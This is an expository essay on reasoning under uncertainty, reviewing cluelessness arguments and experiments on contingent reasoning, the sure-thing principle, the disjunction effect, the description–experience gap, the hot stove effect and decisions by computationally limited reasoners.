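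2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect this of A or of B, or to expect that the two would come out equal.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse, partly because many possible consequences have not occurred to anyone.

So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, since we can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

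The argument relies on imprecise beliefs. You consider every reasonable way of filling in what you don't know, and you call A better than B only if A has the higher expected value under all of them. (As the World Cup bet showed, agents with imprecise beliefs may also prefer to avoid free evidence.) With the regulator's 2% reserve, if u could be anything from −100 to 100, limited approval beats refusal throughout the range. If the range is −10,000 to 10,000, neither option wins throughout, and the regulator cannot rank them. DiGiovanni thinks that many everyday problems are like the narrow-range case, while judging an action's consequences for the whole future is like the wide-range case.

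DiGiovanni collects and answers many replies, including one from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argue that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases we lack information about the outcomes and can still weigh one possibility against another. DiGiovanni responds that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing.

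MacAskill and others also suggest that the unknown consequences cancel out, since we have no idea which way they point. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consequence should change our beliefs about the rest and so upset the balance. This objection is not decisive by itself. A Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior, so the fact that a discovery could upset the balance does not mean that the balance is already uneven. But people have already made many such discoveries, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the unknown consequences still balanced exactly.

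Another critic, Ngo, points out that everyday decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen consequences, yet we do not seem to be clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that coarse understanding becomes a problem only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The third premise is therefore a matter of degree, and DiGiovanni accepts that disagreements about it rest partly on intuitions that are hard to spell out.

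Others, including Richard Chappell and Andreas Mogensen, argue that one of the premises must be false because some actions are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni replies that we cannot directly perceive which action has better total consequences, and that our intuitions are unreliable on a question this complex.

If A must win under every reasonable assumption, a wide enough range of assumptions will always prevent a comparison, which is the same weakness Hansen and Marinacci saw in robust choice. DiGiovanni regards narrowing the range to a single best guess as arbitrary, but deciding which assumptions are reasonable enough to include also takes judgement. DiGiovanni mentions that someone who finds the argument partly convincing might save their resources until the consequences are clearer. But saving has unforeseen consequences too, so anyone who accepts all three premises has no impartial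 reason to prefer it either.

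## How well do people reason across several possibilities?

Averaging over hypotheses requires working out what each action would lead to in every case before knowing which case holds. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and planning a response to each possible test result requires it too. In most of the experiments below, people make many mistakes even though they have a complete list of cases and only a little arithmetic to do, so missing models and heavy computation cannot explain the mistakes.

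### One uncertain firm or two certain ones

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked people to bid for firms. An owner would accept any bid that at least matched the firm's value, and the firm would then be worth 1.5 times that value to the buyer. One group bid for a single firm whose value was equally likely to be 20 or 120. Another group bid for two firms, one valued at 20 and the other at 120, and had to offer both owners the same price.

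| Price offered | Profit on the firm worth 20 | Profit on the firm worth 120 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +10 | 0 (no sale) | +10 |
| 120 | −90 | +60 | −30 |

The best price is 20, because a bid of 120 loses more on the first firm than it gains on the second. No other price is worth considering, since a bid of 50, for example, buys the same firm as a bid of 20 and costs 30 more. The calculation is the same for the uncertain firm, except that the bidder gets only one of the two results for a given bid. The researchers doubled the payoffs in that version, so on average a bid of 20 earns 10 and a bid of 120 loses 30, the same as with two firms.

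The participants, 371 American workers on an online marketplace, received no feedback on their bids. They made 20 bids with values far apart, like these, and then five with values so close that the higher price was best. For example, with values of 50 and 54, bidding 54 for two firms earns 48 and bidding 50 earns 25. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted people as successful if they bid the lower value throughout rounds 16 to 20 and the higher value throughout rounds 21 to 25. Just under 20% succeeded with the uncertain firm, compared with 41.5% with the two certain ones.

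A third group bid for a single firm whose value they knew, and 62.6% consistently bid exactly that value. Adding a second value lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points, and making the value uncertain lowered it by another 22. On this measure, uncertainty accounts for about half of the difficulty. Uncertainty's share was 40% in a second sample that had first practised on single firms. It was about 70% when the researchers compared the median participant's earnings instead of strategies.

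A bidder who enjoys risk might reasonably offer 120 for the uncertain firm to get a 50% chance of a large profit. To test this, the researchers also offered people the same gambles with the gains and losses written out. About 69% of those who had bid for the uncertain firm never chose the risky gamble, and adjusting for these choices did not shrink the gap between the groups. There was also a gap in the final five rounds, where the higher price is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. In those rounds, 48% of people bidding for the uncertain firm always bid correctly, compared with 65% of those bidding for the two certain firms.

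The most likely explanation is that uncertainty lets people stop thinking too early. Someone considering a bid of 120 for the uncertain firm can work out that they would gain if its value is high, and stop before considering the case where its value is low. Someone bidding 120 for two firms will own both, so they must count the loss on the less valuable firm to work out their profit.

Participants' written advice to future bidders fits this explanation. Only 27% of those with the uncertain firm mentioned all four outcomes in the table, compared with 53% of those with two firms. In both groups, people who mentioned all four were far more likely to have bid well. Others who had bid for the uncertain firm mentioned only the large gain from buying the valuable firm, yet most of them turned down the equivalent gamble when they saw its loss written out.

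The advice helped much less than one might expect. Each new bidder saw advice from five people, and almost all of them saw at least one piece that covered all four outcomes. Their success rate was still only 24% with the uncertain firm, compared with 73% with two firms. Each group had only about 40 people, but the difference is large.

The same researchers found a smaller effect in a guessing game. Six of ten boxes are green and four are red, and you win $10 if you guess the colour of a box drawn at random. You divide 100 tickets between the two colours, and the computer draws one ticket to set your guess. Putting all 100 on green wins 60% of the time. Many people put 60 on green and 40 on red, which wins only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). When the guess applied to all ten boxes and paid $1 for each match, the share of people who consistently chose the best division rose by about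 10 percentage points.

Picturing 1,000 drugs instead of one, as the regulator did with its laboratory test, likewise replaces an uncertain case with many certain ones. The experiments by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues do not show whether this works as well when the uncertainty is real. Someone who bids for two firms receives both profits, whereas a regulator that pictures 1,000 drugs still has to rule on one.

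### Good choices in each case, bad choices before it is known

People may fail at contingent reasoning even when they know what to do in each case. Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa showed this in a 2014 voting experiment. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) explains it with a slightly different version. A jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and a computer draws one. You and two computer voters vote on the ball's colour, and you win a prize if the majority is right. You cannot see the ball, but you know that one computer voter always votes red and the other always votes for the ball's true colour.

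Blue is the better vote because your vote matters only if the two computers disagree, and they disagree only if the ball is blue. If the ball is red, both computers vote red and you win whichever way you vote. Most people still vote red because red is more common.

In the 2014 experiment, at least 70% of participants voted correctly when they saw the computers' votes first and their own vote could decide the result. When the same people then had to vote without seeing the computers' votes, only about 20% did. They could draw the right conclusion from a disagreement between the computers when they saw one, but they didn't consider that case when it was only a possibility.

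Changing the instructions can help people even when it gives them no new information. In a later experiment, about 15% voted correctly under the usual description. This rose to 54% when the researchers explained that if the computers agreed, their colour would stand, and asked people to choose a colour for the case in which the computers disagreed. Niederle and Vespa use the term "failure of contingent thinking" only for mistakes that this kind of help removes. By that definition, the 46% who still voted wrongly must have had a different difficulty or an additional one.

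### Is the problem uncertainty or the number of cases?

A later experiment with 162 students at Ohio State University points to a smaller role for uncertainty. Each student plays an employer who must set a wage before knowing which of two candidates will apply. Each candidate has a minimum acceptable wage and would bring in a known amount of revenue. The harder version has two jobs and two wages to set, so more combinations of acceptance and refusal matter.

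Of the students who faced uncertainty, 26.5% answered all nine one-job problems correctly, but only 3.5% answered all nine two-job problems correctly. The number of cases had a larger effect than any other feature the experiment varied. Removing the uncertainty helped students with two-job problems but made no detectable difference with one-job problems.

Some of the wrong answers may reflect wavering attitudes to risk rather than reasoning errors. In a third of the problems, the best wage depended on the student's attitude to risk, so an answer counted as correct only if it matched the student's later choice between equivalent gambles.

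The two experiments are compatible, because the firm experiment never tested more than two values. The Ohio State students may also have been better at such problems than the online workers, so two values might have been too few to reveal the effect of uncertainty. Neither result gives reason to expect that a regulator would reason well across a dozen hypotheses.

### Stating beliefs before the evidence arrives

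An ideal reasoner would choose the same response to a test result before seeing it as after. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested whether this holds for people's beliefs. A computer picked one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag contained, and stated the probability that the ball came from a particular bag.

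One group of 150 people answered after seeing the ball's colour. A second group answered beforehand, giving one probability for a blue ball and another for an orange ball on the same screen. A third group also answered beforehand but for only one colour, which the computer chose. The table shows how far the groups' answers were, on average, from those that Bayes' rule gives.

| When people answered | Average error (percentage points) |
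| --- | --- |
| After seeing the ball | 7.2 |
| Before, for both colours | 9.6 |
| Before, for one colour | 11.2 |

Answering in advance for both colours raised the error by a third. The group that considered only one colour did worst, which suggests that the difficulty comes from imagining evidence that has not arrived rather than from giving two answers. Comparing the two colours can even help, depending on the bags.

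If one bag is 70% blue and the other is 30% blue, a blue ball favours the first bag as strongly as an orange ball favours the second, so working out one answer gives you the other. With symmetric bags like these, people who answered in advance for both colours did about as well as those who had seen the ball. People who answered for only one colour were still 4.5 points less accurate.

Now suppose the first bag is 30% blue and the second is 95% blue. The probability that the ball came from the first bag is 24% if it is blue and 93% if it is orange. Someone who assumed the two colours were equally informative would say 76% for orange. About 14% of the pairs of answers for asymmetric bags showed this mistake, which explains why errors grew as the bags became more asymmetric. For asymmetric bags overall, answering in advance for both colours raised the error by 3.3 points.

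Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to predict the result. Of these, 61% expected no significant difference between answering in advance for both colours and answering after seeing the ball. Another 37% expected the advance answers to be more accurate, and only one economist expected them to be less accurate.

On average, people in every group changed their beliefs too little in response to the evidence, and those who imagined a single colour changed theirs least. This matters when deciding whether to run a test, because the decision depends on how much you expect each result to change your mind. Aina and colleagues suggest that a doctor who underestimates that change will order too few tests. In an extreme case, a regulator that expected a flag to raise the probability of harm to only 20%, instead of 47%, would still prefer limited approval after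 a flag and might dismiss the test as useless.

The regulator's test correctly identifies 80% of harmful drugs and 90% of safe ones. If its staff decide in advance how to respond to each result, so that they don't overreact later, they should calculate the posterior probabilities rather than rely on how convincing they imagine a flag would be.

### The sure-thing principle

Some decisions shouldn't require probabilities. In an example of Savage's, a businessman considering buying a property thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He decides that he would buy if the Democrat were going to win, and also if the Republican were. He should therefore buy without waiting for the election. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and thought that hardly any other principle of decision-making was so readily accepted.

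Averaging over hypotheses obeys the principle, since it never picks an action that does worse in every case. This assumes that the purchase does not affect who wins. It also follows that if your choice makes no difference in one case, you should choose as though that case had been ruled out.

In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested this second form on 1,164 people. One of their five problems comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and you choose between a bet that pays $10 if it is red or blue and a bet that pays $10 if it is yellow or blue. A blue ball pays $10 either way, so you only need to decide whether you would rather bet on red or yellow if the ball were not blue.

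In the standard version, people saw only a list of the two bets. In the second, they read that a blue ball would pay $10 and chose between red and yellow in case the ball was not blue. In both versions, people chose before the draw and the payoffs were the same. According to Niederle and Vespa, 42% of people broke the principle by choosing differently in the two versions.

Across the five problems, which included an auction and a vote like the one above, between 20% and 70% of people broke the principle. In four of the five, departures from standard decision theory were about half as common in the second version. In the fifth, the form of Allais's problem in which 89 of 100 tickets pay the same whichever option you take, about as many people moved away from consistent choices as towards them.

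These results suggest that some people answer Ellsberg's problem as they do because they never consider the case in which their choice matters. Others may dislike unknown probabilities, which is the usual explanation. There is less reason to think that clearer thinking would remove the inconsistency in people's answers to Allais's problem.

Esponda and Vespa also tried telling people when their choice would matter, without asking them to choose for that case. This produced no statistically significant improvement in either of the two problems where they tried it. People seem to need help imagining themselves in the relevant case, even after learning which case it is.

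### Paying for a result that changes nothing

The best-known violations of the sure-thing principle come from *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992). Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, decline it, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. More than half said they would buy if they had passed, and more than half said the same if they had failed. But when they would not learn the result for two days, only about a third would buy immediately and 61% would pay the $5.

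For a student who would go whether they passed or failed, the exam result has no value for this decision, so the $5 is wasted. Tversky and Shafir suggest that such students would go to celebrate if they passed and to console themselves if they failed. Until they know the result, neither reason clearly applies, so they put off the decision. People followed the principle once they were aware of what they would choose in each case.

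About 30% chose to pay even when they already knew whether they had passed, perhaps because they wanted more time, so not knowing accounts only for the rise from about 30% to 61%. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and confirmed the finding. The effect was somewhat larger than in the original, 0.30 compared with 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the replication record in FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*.

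Ziano and colleagues did not confirm a companion result about gambling. Tversky and Shafir had asked people to imagine taking a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then offered them the same bet again. Of 98 people, 69% accepted after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% accepted when they did not know the first bet's outcome.

Earlier researchers also had trouble repeating this. In *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos ran a version with 1,119 people. They found the effect only among the more risk-averse, and only when the questions where the first gamble's result was known came first. When the questions where it was unknown came first, risk-averse people became more willing to gamble under uncertainty, not less.

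Even the original percentages alone do not show that anyone broke the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, imagine a population in which half would accept the second bet only after a known win and half only after a known loss. Acceptance is then 50% after a win, 50% after a loss and zero when the result is unknown. Nobody has broken the principle, because nobody would accept in both known cases.

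They derive a test that works on group percentages. If everyone obeys the principle, then

a + b − 1 ≤ u ≤ a + b

where a and b are the shares who accept after a win and after a loss, and u is the share who accept without knowing. The lower limit holds because at least a + b − 1 of the population must accept in both known cases, and all of those people should accept when the result is unknown. For the gamble, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.28, and the observed 0.36 is above it.

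The stronger evidence is that 26 of the 98 people accepted the bet after a win and after a loss but refused it when they did not know whether they had won or lost. Broekaert and colleagues caution that choices are partly random, so one set of three answers does not prove that a person's preferences are inconsistent. In their large experiment, only 6% to 8% of people gave this pattern of answers for a comparable bet. The evidence from the holiday study that people pay for useless information is therefore much stronger than the evidence from the gamble that they refuse attractive bets.

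### Predicting from the likeliest category

People also simplify by settling on one possibility and ignoring the rest. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross studied this in *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations* (1994). They showed people drawings grouped by the child who made them and asked which child had probably made a new drawing of a given shape. They then asked how likely the new drawing was to have another feature, such as a particular colour.

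Suppose a new triangle is 60% likely to be Anna's and 40% likely to be Ben's. Half of Anna's drawings are black, and colour does not depend on shape for either of them. If 90% of Ben's drawings are black, the probability that the triangle is black is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. If only 10% of Ben's are black, it is 34%. Someone who considers only Anna will say 50% in both cases.

Murphy and Ross found that people often based their predictions on only the most likely category. Changing the less likely child's drawings made little difference to their predictions, even though they had said they were unsure which child made the new one. This differs from underweighting rare events, since the neglected category can be quite likely. A regulator would be making the same mistake if it treated a drug as safe because it was probably safe.

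People can take a less likely possibility into account when something brings it to mind. In later experiments, Ross and Murphy used stories such as one about a man approaching a house, who is probably an estate agent but might be a burglar. People tended to reason only about the estate agent, unless the question concerned something they associated with burglars, such as whether the man would check the windows.

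## How well do people learn from what they observe?

People who reason badly about imagined evidence might still learn well from real observations. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people who read the odds of a gamble with people who discover them by trying it.

### Reading the odds or sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed one payoff drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press the buttons for free as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. The table shows how many people chose the risky option in four of the six problems.

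| Risky option | Safe option | After reading | After sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the people who sampled acted as if the rarer outcome mattered less. In the first row, for example, the rarer outcome is the 20% chance of winning nothing, which makes the risky option less attractive. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

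Each percentage comes from only 25 people, and later work found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets covering more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, and much smaller when both were risky.

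People who read the odds also misjudge them, so the gap does not show that reading is better than sampling. They tend to act as if rare events were more likely than stated, which may help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In each of the first two rows of the table, the risky option is worth 3.2 on average. More of the samplers than the readers chose it in the first row, but fewer did in the second.

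### What a small sample leaves out

The students who sampled made a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each gamble. In the meta-analysis the median was 20. Samples this small can easily miss a rare outcome. An outcome with a 1% probability will not appear in 20 draws 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ = 0.82), and it takes 69 draws to have an even chance of seeing it.

Such samples are right on average, but most of them underestimate a rare danger. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and the danger has a 1% chance of appearing on each draw, about 818 will never see it, 165 will see it once and 17 will see it more than once. Those who do see it observe at least five times its true rate, which balances the many who never see it.

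In Haifa, 78% of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, and what they saw affected their choices. Among those who had seen a good rare outcome too seldom, 23% chose the gamble that offered it, compared with 58% of the rest. Wulff and colleagues found that in 36% of trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared.

An ideal reasoner would learn little from so few draws. Suppose an option is equally likely to carry a 1% danger or none. Twenty clean draws lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to only 45%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 5%. (The same arithmetic applies to clean safety tests of an AI system.)

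A small sample can also make a choice look easier than it is. In the meta-analysis, the average payoffs of the two options differed by about 40% in people's samples, compared with 19% in the written descriptions. People chose the option with the higher average in their sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed at least one. For example, to a person who draws ten zeros from the gamble with the 10% chance of 32, the certain 3 looks clearly better.

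### What remains when samples are large

If small samples fully explained the gap, it would disappear once people drew enough. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, using the same six problems with students in Basel. One group sampled for low stakes, a second for stakes ten times as high, and a third had to draw 100 times. The last column below shows how often people chose the option favoured by the rare outcome, which is either the option with a rare good outcome or the alternative to an option with a rare bad one.

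| Group | Median draws | Samples missing the rare outcome | Chose the favoured option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the odds | – | – | 59% |
| Low stakes | 11 | 50% | 34% |
| High stakes | 33 | 25% | 46% |
| Required draws | 100 | 10% | 44% |

Tripling the number of draws closed about half of the gap, and tripling it again closed no more. With about 40 people in each sampling group, the difference between 46% and 44% means little, but both are well below 59%. Poor memory for rare outcomes probably does not explain the remaining gap, because people in the second and third groups slightly overestimated how often those outcomes had appeared when Hau and colleagues asked them.

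Wulff and colleagues instead looked only at trials in which the frequencies people saw happened to be within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

Another possible cause is that people give more weight to what they saw last. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of choices, and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people chose when to stop. Someone who stops as soon as one option looks good enough will tend to have late draws that agree with the choice, even with a perfect memory. The pattern did not appear when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, so it probably does not explain the gap that Hau and colleagues found after 100 draws.

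It is also unclear whether people underweight the rare events they do see. In studies that estimated how people weigh the frequencies in their own samples, Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting.

### Good reasons to be less sure

Even if a sample matches the true probabilities exactly, the person who drew it does not know that. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, give the example of a manager who has seen five companies launch a risky new product. One earned $12 million and the others earned nothing. The manager can launch the product too, or keep an old one that reliably earns $2 million.

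The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above one in six. A manager who knows that the chance is 20% can be sure that it is better. A manager who has only seen one success in five launches, and who started out treating every success rate as equally likely, should still think there is a 26% probability that the rate is below one in six.

This doubt alone is not a reason to keep the old product. With the same prior, the manager's average estimate of the success rate after five launches is 2/7, or 29%, so the new product is worth $3.4 million on average, compared with $2.4 million at a known 20%. But if the manager's earlier experience suggests a success rate of 10%, and deserves as much weight as ten launches, the combined record is two successes in 15. The new product is then worth $1.6 million, and the manager should keep the old one. A person who has only a sample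 also needs a prior, so two reasonable people can see the same five launches and choose differently.

Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments, with 513 people in all, to measure how much of the gap comes from this kind of uncertainty. One group sampled gambles, a second saw the record of someone else's draws, and a third read probabilities equal to the frequencies in those draws. Everyone knew which payoffs were possible.

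The difference between reading a record and reading probabilities accounted for 33% of the gap. The rest came from the difference between drawing a sample and reading a record of one, though that difference could be due to chance. People who decided from samples, whether their own or someone else's, responded more strongly to how good the evidence was than people who read probabilities, and more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

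### The hot stove effect

Draws were free in these experiments, but people often learn about an option only by taking it. Mark Twain described a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001) called this kind of learning the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

Suppose a doctor can prescribe a new drug instead of the usual one. The new drug is worth 3 more than the usual one to half of patients and 1 less to the other half, so on average it is better by 1. The doctor judges the new drug by the average of its results so far.

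1. If the first patient does badly, the average is −1, and the doctor goes back to the usual drug.
2. The doctor then sees no more results from the new drug, so the false impression lasts.
3. If the first patient does well, the average is 3, which is too high. But the doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and later results bring the estimate down towards 1.

A doctor who keeps prescribing the drug until its average falls below zero has a 54% chance of eventually giving up the better treatment. In most of these cases, the doctor gives it up after one patient. Further experience corrects an estimate that is too high but not one that is too low.

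Doctors who learned this way would look averse to risk and to new treatments even if they disliked neither, because an option with variable results is more likely to disappoint early than a steady one with the same average. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies this idea to people who start a company, lose heavily and return to paid employment without learning what founding a company is usually worth.

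Denrell and March show that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also keeps people longer with options that really are bad. If the doctor waits for three results before judging the drug, the chance of giving it up falls from 54% to 25%. But if the drug is harmful, at least three patients will have taken it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose an option less often when they think it is worse, and the bias arises even if they never drop the option completely.

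Some evidence of the effect comes from outside the laboratory. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of the research, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin in which executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, but the executives may also have learned something true about debt.

Missing information only partly explains why people are slow to return to an option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which the value of an option changed over time. People made the better choice 44% of the time when the option was improving and 67% of the time when it was getting worse. When they also saw what the option they passed up would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%. This extra information removed only about half of the difference.

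### Selective search and stopping too soon

A false impression can also survive when people keep sampling both options. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave about 600 people two bags with the same mixture of coloured balls, three-quarters of them one colour. People first saw 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, with the colours in the same proportions, but they came to think that the bag they had seen more often held a larger share of the common colour. They then made 84 draws of their own, with a little money at stake.

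In one experiment, some draws lost money and the rest had no effect. When losses were rare, people took 60% of their draws from the bag they thought was better, and the perceived difference between the bags shrank only from 9 percentage points to 7. When losses were common, people divided their draws more evenly, and the perceived difference fell from 14 points to 1. In a second experiment, draws could win money but not lose it, and the perceived difference fell to 4 points or less, too small to distinguish from zero.

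The difference between 7 points and 4 points is too small to establish Vanlooy and colleagues' conclusion that false impressions last longer when people are trying to avoid losses. People preferred the bag they expected to do better, and so learned less about the other one, but this does not show that they wanted to confirm what they believed. Even when losses were rare, they drew from the other bag about 34 times on average, so a lack of evidence may not fully explain why the impression lasted.

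The free-sampling experiments are similarly ambiguous. Wulff and colleagues found that in the last fifth or so of their draws, people increasingly sampled the option they were about to choose. They may have been looking for reassurance or checking their favourite before committing to it.

Stopping early is often reasonable. Hau and colleagues describe a student who stopped after seven draws, when the options seemed to differ by 1.3 cents. People also drew three times as often when the stakes were ten times as high, as they should if they consider the value of information.

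People's reasons for stopping may be a bigger problem. In one study in the meta-analysis, people drew 16 times when the payoffs varied and 11 times when every payoff from an option was the same. This may be partly because longer samples are more likely to show variation. But if an unbroken run of good results leads people to stop, they will stop soonest when they may not yet have seen a rare danger.

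### When people have both a warning and experience

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) uses the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella as its main example. The vaccine causes a seizure in at least 2 of every 10,000 children. A parent who reads this may give the risk too much weight. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one seizure, and so may give the risk too little weight. The two can therefore disagree even if both know the statistic.

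When people have both a description and their own experience, they often rely more on the experience. Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose between described gambles. Most of them disappeared or reversed after people made a few choices with feedback, even though they could still read the full odds. A warning also has more influence before people start than after a series of safe experiences, so a regulator should not wait for complaints before publishing a known risk.

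Sometimes people have a description of one option and experience of the other, like a patient comparing a familiar medicine with one in a leaflet. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) recreated this situation with gambles. People favoured neither the described option nor the sampled one, and they weighed payoffs and probabilities the same way for both. They also tended to take more samples from the sampled option than people who had to sample both. How people treat a described risk therefore seems to depend partly on what they compare it with.

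### Dangers that have not yet occurred

Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to leave. The last eruption was in 1944, so most of them have never seen one. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate what such experience teaches with a rule due to Laplace. If n days have passed without an eruption, and every daily probability of eruption was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next m days will also be quiet is

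(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 20 quiet years, or about 7,300 days, the probability of a quiet tomorrow is 99.99%. But the same formula gives only a 50% probability that the next 20 years will be quiet. A resident who judges by daily experience can be right about tomorrow and badly wrong about the period for which a house has to last. (This is not a forecast for Vesuvius, because it ignores geology and all earlier eruptions.)

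If the danger does occur, people may overreact for a time and then relax. In one study that Hertwig and Wulff describe, young drivers took fewer risks for at least two months after a severe collision, but took more again in the third month. A study of 1,300 settlements found that people moved to safer ground after major floods, but the next generation moved back towards the river.

The absence of harm so far is evidence of safety only if harm would probably have appeared by now. Lung cancer from smoking typically takes decades to develop, so a young smoker's first years look much the same whether or not smoking kills. The useful evidence comes from older smokers, and the young smoker learns of it through description rather than personal experience.

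## When does each approach suit a reasoner with limited time and computing power?

Averaging over two hypotheses takes a few seconds. But if the drug might interact badly with any of 20 other medicines, and each interaction is independent of the rest, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and in principle the regulator must evaluate each action under every one. Settling one interaction by observation leaves 524,288 combinations, and settling ten leaves 1,024.

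### What each approach costs to compute

An observation halves the number of hypotheses to average over only if it settles a question for certain. A test that is sometimes wrong changes the probabilities but rules out no hypotheses, so the reasoner must still average over all of them.

Averaging can also take much less computation than working through every combination of interactions. If each interaction does a fixed amount of damage regardless of the others, the regulator can average over each of the 20 separately and add the results. It needs the full list of combinations only if the effects depend on each other, for example if two mild interactions are deadly together.

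Other problems have no such shortcut, and the number of hypotheses grows even faster. Ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways, and six variables can have over 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014, *One and Done?*).

Calculating an observation's value in advance can take more computation than averaging. To value settling one interaction, the regulator must average over the remaining 524,288 combinations for each of the two possible answers, which is as much work as the original average. Comparing all 20 interactions takes 20 times as long. The regulator could also settle several interactions together, but comparing all of the roughly one million possible sets means evaluating about 1.1 trillion cases for each action. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* describes such calculations as potentially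 prohibitive for people, who must simulate future events to do them. Yet people often choose informative observations, and even preschool children run small experiments to find out how a toy works.

You can also observe without first estimating how useful the observation will be. If reading a label takes five seconds and working out whether to read it takes an hour, it is better to read the label.

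### Thinking as a form of observation

Thinking, like a laboratory test, takes time and may change what you do. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, therefore treats inference as a kind of action, and uses the value of information to analyse when to reason further. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar idea for programs that must decide how long to search before acting. The value of a computation is

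E[U(action chosen after computing)] − E[U(best action now)] − cost of computing

The usual way of calculating the value of information leaves out the computing time that information can save. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, imagine a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1 million to you, locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Someone offers to sell you the first 20 digits of the combination. If you can try one combination per second, knowing those digits cuts the time to try every possibility from almost 35,000 years to 12 days. The usual calculation still values the digits at nothing, because each of the 1,000 numbers remains equally likely after you learn them.

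Now suppose a label on the safe gives the product of two large prime numbers and states that the smaller one is the combination. An ideal reasoner would know the combination at once, so it would pay nothing to hear it. You have the same information but would still pay for the answer, or for a computer to work it out.

A limited reasoner must also decide how accurate its answer needs to be. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, you win $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer and get $1 for passing. If you think both answers equally likely, guessing earns nothing on average, so you should pass. A quick method that is right 90% of the time raises your average to $800, and a slow method that is always right raises it to $1,000. The slow method is worth using only if the extra time costs you less than $200.

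The same reasoning can justify ignoring evidence. Suppose you win 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, and lose 0.02 for each report you read. Each report points to the right hypothesis 70% of the time. If you must fix the number of reports in advance, you do best with five, which makes you right 84% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that reasoners who stop like this will give too much weight to first impressions. Two people with slightly different starting beliefs can read the same reports and reach opposite conclusions, because one becomes confident and stops before the stronger evidence arrives.

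Some questions need little thought, but it is hard to know which ones. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, an AI model that chooses between options in a single pass through its network, without writing out intermediate steps. Jev answered 97.5% of the questions that a reference language model could also solve in one pass, but only 74% of the others. When given an out-of-date summary of the situation, Jev followed it. Yang and colleagues conclude that checking such summaries requires a model that reasons.

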